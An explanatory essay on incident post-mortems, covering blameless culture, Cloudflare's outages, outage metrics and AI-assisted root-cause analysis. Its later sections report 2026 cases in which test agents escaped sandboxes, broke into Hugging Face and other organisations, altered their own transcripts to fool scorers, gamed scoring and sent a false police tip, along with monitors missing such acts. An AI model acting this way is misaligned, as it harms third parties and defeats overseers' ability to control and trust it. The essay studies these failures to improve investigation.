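Major outages can happen without any component failing, and a new chapter in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) begins with this problem. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) examines an incident in which Google Maps showed the word "balance" beside the names of some American cities. The names came from a US Census dataset that had passed Google's evaluation. Barroso compares a root cause analysis of the incident with CAST, a method for finding out why the controls around a system, including people and procedures, allowed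 a harmful result.

### Accountability and just culture

Some engineers think blamelessness lets people avoid responsibility. Stay SaaSy's *Blameful Post-Mortems* describes blamelessness as an industry standard and objects that "Fault isn't a four letter word." Suppose an engineer switches off a required safety check for the third time because it slows her down, and an outage follows. If the post-mortem mentions only that the check was easy to switch off, her colleagues may conclude that the check is optional.

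Allspaw asks whether blameless post-mortems let everyone "off the hook". He answers no, but adds that it depends on what the phrase means. Engineers aren't punished for their mistakes, but they have to give a full account of them, help design the remedy and teach others to avoid the same errors. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability".

Allspaw places blameless post-mortems within a just culture, the principle behind the FAA's waiver of penalties. Under such a policy, a manager could discipline an engineer who kept disabling a check, but not one who disabled it once after misreading the instructions.

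It is hard to decide which case is which. The FAA lists the exceptions to its waiver in writing, so a pilot can look them up before she files. Allspaw says that managers need the people who do the work to tell them where acceptable behaviour ends, but he does not describe a procedure or say what happens to someone who goes too far. An engineer deciding how much to admit will probably go by what happened to the last person who admitted something. Nash says that if executives want someone to blame for a failure, their attitude will define the culture whatever the reviewers do.

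Blameless writing may also protect the wrong people. If a manager postponed a repair three times to release new features, a post-mortem can leave out the manager's name, but it should include the three decisions, their dates and the reasons. If the investigators of the Washington collision had tried to spare the feelings of the controllers' superiors by leaving out the controllers' proposals, they would have missed much of the explanation. *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, from the newsletter The Friday Deploy, similarly argues that people do make mistakes, and that reviewers should discuss them openly and then look for the underlying causes.

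### Unfinished action items

Good published figures on how many action items engineers complete are hard to find, and Google does not publish its completion rate. Google's workbook warns that teams often forget action items that are not formally tracked. To prevent this, Google files each item in its software bug tracker and, twice a year, holds a week in which the engineers who close the most items win small prizes.

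Cloudflare has publicly documented one case. On 5 December 2025, 17 days after its November outage, its network failed again for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of its web traffic. While protecting customers from a newly disclosed security flaw, engineers switched off an internal testing tool that was interfering with this work. Their instruction reached the whole network within seconds and triggered an old bug. The company believed that changes it had planned after the November outage would have helped prevent this one, but it had not finished them.

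Those changes would have limited the damage one update could do. Cloudflare had described them to hundreds of customers, yet the four fixes in its November account did not include releasing configuration changes gradually. Two weeks after the second outage, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) made gradual release the most important part of a new plan, because in both outages a faulty setting had reached the entire network almost at once.

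Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) defends the company by arguing that known risks take time to fix. That seems fair, since the 17 days between the November and December outages were very little time to rebuild how a global network distributes its settings. Cloudflare aimed to meet its main goals by the end of March 2026 and was still running emergency drills in April. But a company can take temporary precautions while it builds a permanent fix. Cloudflare locked down all changes to its network after the December outage, and its account of the November outage mentions no such step.

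When it announced that the work was complete, Cloudflare said it had also turned the lessons into written rules for its programmers. One rule bans the shortcut that caused the November crash, and AI software checks new code against the rules. Cloudflare says the rules would have caught the bugs behind both outages before the code was released. This is probably right, but people who already knew about those bugs wrote the rules, so it is weak evidence that the rules will catch the next bug.

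### What published reports can measure

Nash's evidence comes from the Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, which collects public accounts of software failures, from brief status updates to full post-mortems. It held more than 1,800 reports when InfoQ described it and almost 10,000, from 613 organisations, by her 2022 talk. In the earlier set, companies had resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours, and only about a quarter of the reports named a root cause or used root cause analysis. Few reports covered near misses, perhaps because they are harder to detect and companies see little benefit in publicising them.

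Many companies judge whether they are improving by their mean time to resolve, the average length of an outage. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) argues that this average is useless for that purpose because most outages are short and a few are extremely long. Suppose a company has ten outages in spring, nine of 30 minutes and one of 10 hours, for an average of 87 minutes. By summer its engineers resolve every outage 10% faster, but two of the ten outages happen to be long ones, so the average rises to about 130 minutes.

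Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer, used simulation to test whether average incident length reliably shows improvement. He split a few hundred real incidents in half, shortened those in one half, and compared the averages over many runs. Nash's team repeated this with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. In about a third of the runs, the average appeared to get worse even though the incidents had become shorter. The team also found no correlation between an incident's length and its severity, apart from a tiny effect at two companies.

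An outage's duration is hard to define. Measured from 11:20, Cloudflare's November outage lasted 3 hours and 10 minutes until the main recovery and 5 hours and 46 minutes until every service was normal. In its December plan, Cloudflare said the failure lasted about 2 hours and 10 minutes.

Nash would rather count how many people and teams worked on an incident, how many people read the post-mortem, and how often engineers link to it from their code. At IBM, 85 to 100 people attended each monthly meeting about past incidents. These numbers measure attention, but not whether outages become rarer. jabenninghoff agrees that the average misleads but thinks discarding the data is a mistake. Medians describe a typical case better, and enough cases can still reveal a real change. For example, researchers have detected a significant rise in ransomware losses, which are just as unevenly distributed.

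All of these findings depend on what companies choose to publish. When VOID launched, USENIX, an association for computing professionals, cautioned that public reports may be biased or incomplete. Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) encountered incomplete reports when they gathered public ones to test language models in *CloudIR-Bench*. They considered nine cloud services and rejected three because most of their reports gave too little detail about causes and remedies. Even among the services they kept, many reports contained little more than a notice that the problem was over.

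### Language models as investigators

Companies now use language models, the technology behind chatbots, for parts of this work. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes a Google system that reconstructs the timeline of an incident from chat messages, notes and typed commands. Another tool files the action items, assigns them to engineers and exports the finished post-mortem. These tools save engineers tedious work, but they can only use what people wrote down. If the engineer never typed that she thought she was in the test system, someone still has to ask her.

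Google also gives engineers an AI-generated guess at the cause during an incident. In a controlled comparison, this cut the mean time to mitigate (stop the harm) by 10%. Nash distrusts averages of this kind, though Google says it has enough incidents to make the comparison reliable. A smaller company probably could not detect an improvement of that size.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) independently tested how often models find the cause of a failure. It used 90 failures from public datasets, most of which other researchers had collected by deliberately breaking a test system. In all three set-ups, models could decide how to interpret the data, and in two they could also decide what to look up. They named the faulty component first in 65–77% of cases, compared with 16–53% for published AI agents with partly fixed procedures and 6–39% for older statistical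 methods. One of the published agents read the system's logs only if the procedure it had selected included a step for doing so. With stronger models, the three set-ups reached 74–87%.

These scores are impressive, but the task was narrower than a post-mortem. The researchers excluded cases with several separate faults, and a model succeeded by naming the right component. For Cloudflare's outage, "bot management" might have counted as correct, with no mention of the query, the memory limit or the instant distribution. *Crash Report Enhancement with Large Language Models* (2025) also tested whether models could explain the root cause. The models located the faulty code in all 100 crashes that the researchers checked by hand. They explained the root cause completely in 46% of the crashes when they answered directly, and in 58% when they worked as agents.

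A model can also identify the right cause without confirming it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on simulated cloud failures and examined both their answers and the evidence they gathered. The best result was 78% correct on one system and 68% on the other. But in roughly three cases out of ten, GPT-5 identified the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. A post-mortem reviewer could not easily tell such an answer from a wrong one.

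Engineers at Westermo noticed the same weakness when they tried AI-written reports on software tests that had failed overnight. According to *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), they valued the reports mainly for pointing them to the relevant log entries, even when they rejected the proposed cause. They found the models' confidence scores hard to interpret, and a plausible but wrong conclusion could mislead an investigation. Several cooperating agents took about three times as long as a single agent and cost twice as much, with no gain in quality.

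## How AI developers investigate their own failures

A company that builds AI models can write a post-mortem much as Cloudflare did, with a timeline, contributing factors and planned fixes, but the investigation behind it is usually harder.

A language model learns habits such as flattering users in training, when software adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers score well. No line of code corresponds to such a habit, so investigators can't point to a faulty line as Cloudflare's engineers could point to a query that lacked a filter. Investigators have to infer the cause from what the model does and what the company changed before the behaviour appeared.

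A model's answers also vary, because the software that runs it normally picks each word partly at random. Suppose the clothing shop's chatbot gives the wrong refund period in 5% of conversations. An engineer who asks once and gets the right answer has learned very little. She would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

Finally, the model may no longer be available. Developers replace models every few months, and they may restrict access to one after a serious failure. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, the outside investigators could not run the model that had carried out most of the intrusion.

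### What an investigator needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a method for investigating incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The method is adapted from research on human error in fields such as aviation, and it divides contributing factors into three groups.

- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent, and they stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the feedback used in training, the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every conversation) and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary software that connects the model to its tools. In May 2025, for example, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated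 conversations.
- *Contextual factors* belong to a particular use. The task may be vague, a tool may fail, or a web page may contain false information or hidden instructions from an attacker.
- *Cognitive errors* are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use the term to sort mistakes and do not claim that agents think as people do.

In the coat example, the outdated help file is a contextual factor. The shop's decision to connect the chatbot to that file instead of the returns page is a system factor. There may be no cognitive error, since the chatbot reported the file's contents accurately. If the file had given both the old and new return periods and the chatbot had quoted the old one, that would be an error of understanding, and correcting the scaffolding alone might not prevent another.

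An investigator needs the right records to tell these explanations apart. Ezell and colleagues list those records and match each to the factors it can reveal.

| Record | What it contains | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | Standing instructions, and what each piece of software passed on or blocked | System factors |
| User prompts and outside information | The request, and the web pages or files the agent read | Contextual factors |
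| Reasoning traces, answers and actions | The working that the model wrote out before acting, and what it then did | All three |
| Log details | Times, and identifiers for the session and the model | All three |
| System documents and change logs | Training data and methods, and what changed in each version | System factors |
| Exact version and settings | Model version, degree of randomness, and the number that started the random choices | All three, mainly by letting investigators rerun the event |
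| Tool records | Tool version, permissions, errors, and the state of the tool before and after | Contextual factors |

Under one proposal, every incident report would name the exact model version and the tools involved, and developers would keep the complete logs and show them to investigators on request. After a severe incident, investigators might also need to run the same version of the model themselves, perhaps on the developer's premises.

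Without these records, outsiders may be unable to judge whether a developer has fixed the cause of a failure, as happened with a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public notices whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or had recognised that it came from someone else and obeyed it anyway.

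Reasoning traces might have answered that question, but they can mislead. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning is not always the reasoning behind its answer. They also cite 2025 experiments in which OpenAI researchers found that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide it. An investigator might then find no sign of cheating in such a model's reasoning, although a record of its actions could still reveal it.

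Keeping such records puts privacy at risk. An agent's log may contain someone's emails, location, purchases and medical questions, and every extra month of storage leaves more for a thief or careless employee to expose. In 2025 Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers choose to have nothing stored. A 30-day limit would prevent the investigation of the coat, because the records would be gone by day 45, when the customer discovered the error.

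Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a short default period, extending it when someone reports a problem, and storing logs for longer when an agent handles money or performs other sensitive tasks. Public reports could contain redacted logs. This is a sensible compromise, but it works best for failures that people notice quickly, and several of the failures in 2026 went unnoticed for months.

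### Failures that developers investigated alone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It wrote that changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data had "looked beneficial individually" but may have caused the flattery in combination. In a longer account in May, OpenAI added that some expert testers had found the model's manner slightly off before the release. It released the update anyway because its measurements and a trial with users looked good, and it had no specific test for flattery.

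That admission is probably the most useful part of the account, because another developer can act on it without knowing how GPT-4o was trained. The explanation of the cause is weaker. A thorough test of the three changes might require training eight versions of the model, one for each combination, and measuring flattery in each. Only OpenAI had the data to attempt this, and its wording, "may have", suggests that it had not settled the question.

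Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes three faults in the equipment and software that run its model Claude, not in the model itself. Users had complained since early August that Claude was giving worse answers. Some requests were going to servers set up for much longer documents. This misrouting affected 0.8% of requests to one Claude model at first, and 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic. A wrong setting also made some servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips, sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word.

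The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules protected customers by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, but this also kept the engineers from examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

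In both cases, the company that made the mistake chose what to examine and what to publish. Both companies published facts that embarrassed them, so self-investigation has some value, but no outsider could check the conclusions against the logs.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it believed was sealed off from the internet, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

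In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI traced the problem to May, when, during training, agents without internet access began leaving notes for one another in an internal service meant only to supply software packages.

| Date (2026) | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents use the notes as a message board, and some reach the internet | An internal team observes both |
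| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert during an ExploitGym run | Responders find a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | The package service has crashed after heavy use by agents | Responders find that agents had taken control of it, shut it down, preserve its storage and block the known weaknesses |
| 7 July | Tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet by another route | OpenAI does not notice |
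| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–21 July | Another alert leads to the agents | OpenAI connects the two events, informs Hugging Face and tells the public |

People inside OpenAI had therefore seen a message board in May and again in June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response knew neither that it existed nor what it meant. Unlike the controllers' warnings near Washington, which reached their superiors, this one seems to have stopped at a lower level. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it postponed reviewing how it handles such signals. Its account of 27 June includes the advice to let the run continue but not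 the reasoning behind it. John Allspaw, who wrote Etsy's guide to blameless post-mortems, would start with that reasoning, because the decision presumably made sense to the staff on call.

On the same day, Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) compares the length and coverage of the two documents.

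| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Investigators | OpenAI staff, with the security firm CrowdStrike checking key findings | Three outside researchers |
| Time | About five weeks | Six days on site, in three visits |
| Events covered | May to late July | Mostly 7–13 July |
| Evidence | Its own systems and training records, and automated reviews of millions of model runs | About 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and talks with nine OpenAI researchers |
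| Main omission | Why OpenAI's staff did not respond sooner | How training produced the behaviour, whether the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI responded |

The outside researchers found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to the researchers, many agents had tasks that could not be solved by permitted means, and they were looking for a way to deceive the software that would score them.

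The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many already had strong evidence that their tasks were impossible. If OpenAI's explanation is right, a developer could hide the answers better, but if impossible tasks drove the agents to attack the scoring, the developer should remove such tasks or let an agent report that it cannot finish.

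OpenAI also calls the breach an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. These conditions don't seem rare. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved as intended, and OpenAI's own timeline shows agents exchanging messages since May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights OpenAI's finding that its training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. The outside researchers could not test this because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

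### What limited the outside investigation

OpenAI chose the dates the researchers would examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published account. In return, the researchers could state whether it had removed anything important without providing a description they accepted. They reported that it had not, except where they said otherwise. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model.

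The researchers got better evidence with each visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that overrepresents the agents that did the most damage. After the researchers pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had. To check how much was still missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the week in question.

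Some of the transcripts were unreliable because agents had altered them. At least 96, or roughly 7%, contained entries that recorded a different action from the one the agent had carried out. All the examples the researchers found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' written reasoning suggests that they meant to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. But the researchers could not rule out better-hidden changes. A pilot cannot normally rewrite the flight recorder during a flight, and a developer that wants trustworthy logs should similarly store them where agents cannot reach them.

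The researchers also could not question the main model. OpenAI said it had stopped all use of the model on 25 July, four days before the first visit, so its own staff had no access either. Stopping a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevented an obvious experiment: putting the model back in the same situation with one condition changed. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so a later investigation might still be able to run it.

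Three researchers had six days to study 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of words or word fragments. That was far too little time to read them all, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, though only about 5% of the agents ran on it. The model produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The researchers found no case in which it lied to them, but doubted that they would have noticed. They also said they could not have done the work in that time without it. A model from another developer would have been a better choice for at least part of the analysis, since it would have been less likely to share the same biases.

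A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* also appeared, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while restricting it so tightly, and asked for the access that the NTSB has after a plane crash. Aviation investigators decide which questions matter and don't need the airline's consent to publish. The comparison is fair, though the three researchers had no legal power to demand anything. Their account is still by far the best evidence about what the agents did that week.

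### How Anthropic revised its account

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but an outside testing company had mistakenly left the connection open. Anthropic described the events as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its targets were part of a simulation.

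In a later assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and dismissed plain evidence that they were on the real internet. It also regrets drawing strong conclusions about Claude's beliefs from what Claude had written.

The company changed its view after rerunning the events. Its researchers stopped a transcript at a chosen point, edited the evidence available to the model, and let the model continue from that point many times. The NTSB similarly replayed the flight paths near Washington in a simulator, but each rerun of the model can end differently.

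In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and 15 real systems had installed it. When the researchers added signs that the setting was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, without the task, those copies were much more likely to judge that the systems were real.

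Anthropic also did reruns for an unreleased research model that had stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most runs. The model may have stopped the first time by luck, and an investigator with only the original transcript could not have discovered this.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring software would have caught the events. Its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it classified everything as simulated based on that reasoning. This miss and OpenAI's experiments on hidden cheating are strong reasons to record actions as well as reasoning.

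Anthropic also looked for a cause in training, examining models and training data going back more than a year, but found no single root cause. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks additional training against such behaviour explains part of the decline. It is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the setting was simulated.

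Preparing for METR's independent investigation helped Anthropic find a fourth break-in, from January. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had missed, and the break-in was in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found nothing else as serious. METR's agreement with Anthropic is considerably more generous than its agreement with OpenAI. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, covers transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and allows employees to share confidential information. Anthropic also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that people without an agreement can examine it.

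### Months between the event and the notice

The developers differed widely in how soon they noticed such events and told others about them. Several of these dates come from Willison's (2026) running list of such events, *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*.

| Event | When the agents acted (2026) | When the developer knew | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
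| Claude breaks into three organisations | From April | Late July | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | July | 18 September |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | July | By 7 October | 9 October |

Google confirmed its cases only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. The company said they did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each time it recognised a real company. Anthropic's reruns make this a weak reason, since a model that stops once may well continue the next time. Stopping should count for little until somebody has tested the model repeatedly.

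Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, was involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. At least three of these developers attributed their incidents to a mistake that left a test connected to the internet. This is the closest AI equivalent so far to a faulty part fitted to several airlines' planes. If the first developer to notice had promptly warned Irregular, the warning could have reached the others. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that Anthropic has since asked outside testers that run its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

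In July, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for information about unsolved killings, presenting itself as someone who might know about a case. According to Anthropic's account, as the police relayed it, the model was running a test that involved randomly selected websites. Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that a spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it.

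Anthropic informed the police on 7 October and planned to publish a report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. At least 68 days had passed since the tip. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to tell them. A useful post-mortem would give both the date the company noticed the tip and the date it called the police, because better monitoring shortens the time to notice, while the time from then until the call depends on a decision. The delay was harmless in this case because of the spam filter. Had the tip named a real person and reached a detective, an innocent suspect could have been questioned during those two months.

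Anthropic described its agents' activity in a post on 9 October without naming the websites. Two sources told *The New York Times*, which Willison quotes, that agents had also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. Leaving out the names may protect the organisations from embarrassment, but it also makes it harder for others with similar forms to realise they should check their records.

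Some of the best accounts of these failures come from both the tester and the organisation its agents disturbed. In October, agents in a test involving the company Trajectory Labs probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and impersonated its staff. Both organisations published reports in November. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* covers three separate events and states that the agents reached no private data. A website's owner can see every request but not why the agent sent it, while the tester has the agent's instructions and reasoning but may not know how the requests affected the website. Readers can also check the two accounts against each other for disagreements.

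In another case, agents in security tests run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. AISI published a first report about a week later. It counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Unlike in the Irregular cases, the agents had been given internet access on purpose.

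In October, AISI (2026) followed this with a separate study of why the model behaved as it did, and Anthropic analysed the same case independently. Publishing the facts first and the explanation later, as aviation investigators do, avoids the problem Anthropic had in July, when it offered an explanation within days and then had to withdraw it.

Outsiders have found events that no developer had reported. Researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had exchanged thousands of messages through public wikis, and later that the agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared code, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and also found edits by OpenAI's agents. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used a web security service's public records to date agent activity to 6 March or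 earlier, at least two months before the previously known events. They linked at least some of this activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI.

Outside researchers can do this work without anyone's permission, but they can rarely identify a cause. Transluce, the research organisation behind the study of the security service, now publishes a series of these investigations, and one from October lists both the model and its operator as unknown. Their names could be found only in the developer's logs. METR has asked AI companies to record these incidents systematically and to have independent researchers conduct, or at least review, the investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The value of such an investigation into the March activity will depend on whether anyone kept the logs.

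## How public AI incident databases collect events

People outside AI companies rarely see developers' logs, so they mostly study AI failures through public databases built from news coverage. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, identifies three that gather public information about AI harms in general: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. People select and write the AIID's entries, while software produces AIM's.

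### How an event enters the AIID

In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, although she had told it to stop. The agent used OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. The event is Incident 1542 in the AIID. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) explains how the editors turn such an event into a record.

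First, someone submits a source, usually a news article, with its title, author, date and full text. Anyone can do this, and people are invited to submit an event even if they doubt that it qualifies. If the event is already in the database, the submitter also gives its incident number.

An editor then checks that a specific event happened, that an AI system can be identified, that the system helped cause the event, that there was harm or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it, and that at least one source supports the essential facts. To judge the cause, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The email case clearly passes, because the agent itself was acting on the emails. If a company collected staff data to train an AI model and then exposed the data through a misconfigured password system, the case would fail, because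 no AI caused the leak.

If the agent deleted emails, Yue suffered harm. If someone stopped it in time, the event could still qualify as near harm, the AIID's term for a near miss, but only because the intervention came from outside the system. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't qualify, because its safeguard worked. This rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the database, but it also excludes cases from which engineers could learn which safeguards work.

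A source that describes a danger but no qualifying event can enter the database as an "issue", which is roughly what the OECD calls a hazard. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed this category because such sources had built up in the review queue.

For an accepted event, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags the developer, the system, whoever was using it and whoever was harmed. The AIID records public allegations without judging whether they are true, so its titles often include words like "reportedly" and "allegedly". If a chatbot is unnamed, editors must not guess that a particular company built it because that company's products are popular.

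Later articles about the same event go under the same incident number, as do lawsuits, apologies and official findings. If a newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance and a regulator later investigates, the regulator's notice goes into the original record.

If another OpenClaw user lost emails in the same way, the editors could record it as a variant, which is a separate incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If the incidents are less similar, such as when a different agent also ignored an order to stop, they can link the two records as related incidents.

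Editors can revise a record at any time, for example to add a company's response or reword the title. They also merge duplicate labels, such as two spellings of one company's name. But they can edit an old record without bringing it up to current standards, so a search by tag may miss older cases.

### Who builds the AIID

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, publicly launched the AI Incident Database in 2020, with early help from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. The database was partly modelled on the CVE list in computer security, which gives each publicly known software flaw a single identifier so that everyone can refer to it the same way.

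*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 5,866 submissions to it. Of the submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors and the rest were anonymous. By late September 2026, the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed incidents numbered up to 1697. The collection is slightly smaller than that number suggests if editors have retired any duplicates.

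The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, and credits Atherton with contributing 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what one person reads and has time to process.

### How AIM and AIAAIC differ

AIM takes news articles that Event Registry, a commercial service, has already grouped by event. A language model then classifies each group as an incident, a hazard or something else, such as an update on an earlier event. The OECD publishes the model's reasoning beside the entry. This is much faster than human editing. In September 2026, the OECD's page listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AIID.

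The databases also differ in what they collect. The AIID collects any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. AIM uses the OECD's distinction between incidents, in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" harm, and hazards, in which it "could plausibly" do so. AIAAIC has a wider scope, as its full name indicates. It covers "controversies" as well as incidents, and includes algorithms and automation that may not count as AI.

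The table illustrates these differences with two real cases and a hypothetical one from Mengesha and colleagues. Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights, which could have caused a crash. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

| Case | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC |
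|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars run red lights | Incident 8, as near harm | Would be a hazard | Probably within scope |
| Dutch families wrongly accused of fraud | Incident 101, a single record | Would be an incident, probably with several entries | Probably within scope |
| A credit-scoring model penalises certain postcodes, and no journalist notices | Absent | Absent | Absent |

AIM would probably split the Dutch case into several entries, because newspapers covered the scandal for years and AIM's software processes news in a rolling four-day window. Articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. The software also accepts articles that describe a general pattern rather than an event.

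Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in the United States. AIM returned 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AIID returned 12 matches, of which six were individual cases and the rest were reports of safety tests and summaries of many events. AIM's much larger total therefore doesn't mean it covers more events, at least on this subject. The AIID is also easier to check, because anyone can download the whole database, while AIM allows downloads of only 100 results at a time.

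### What the editors learned

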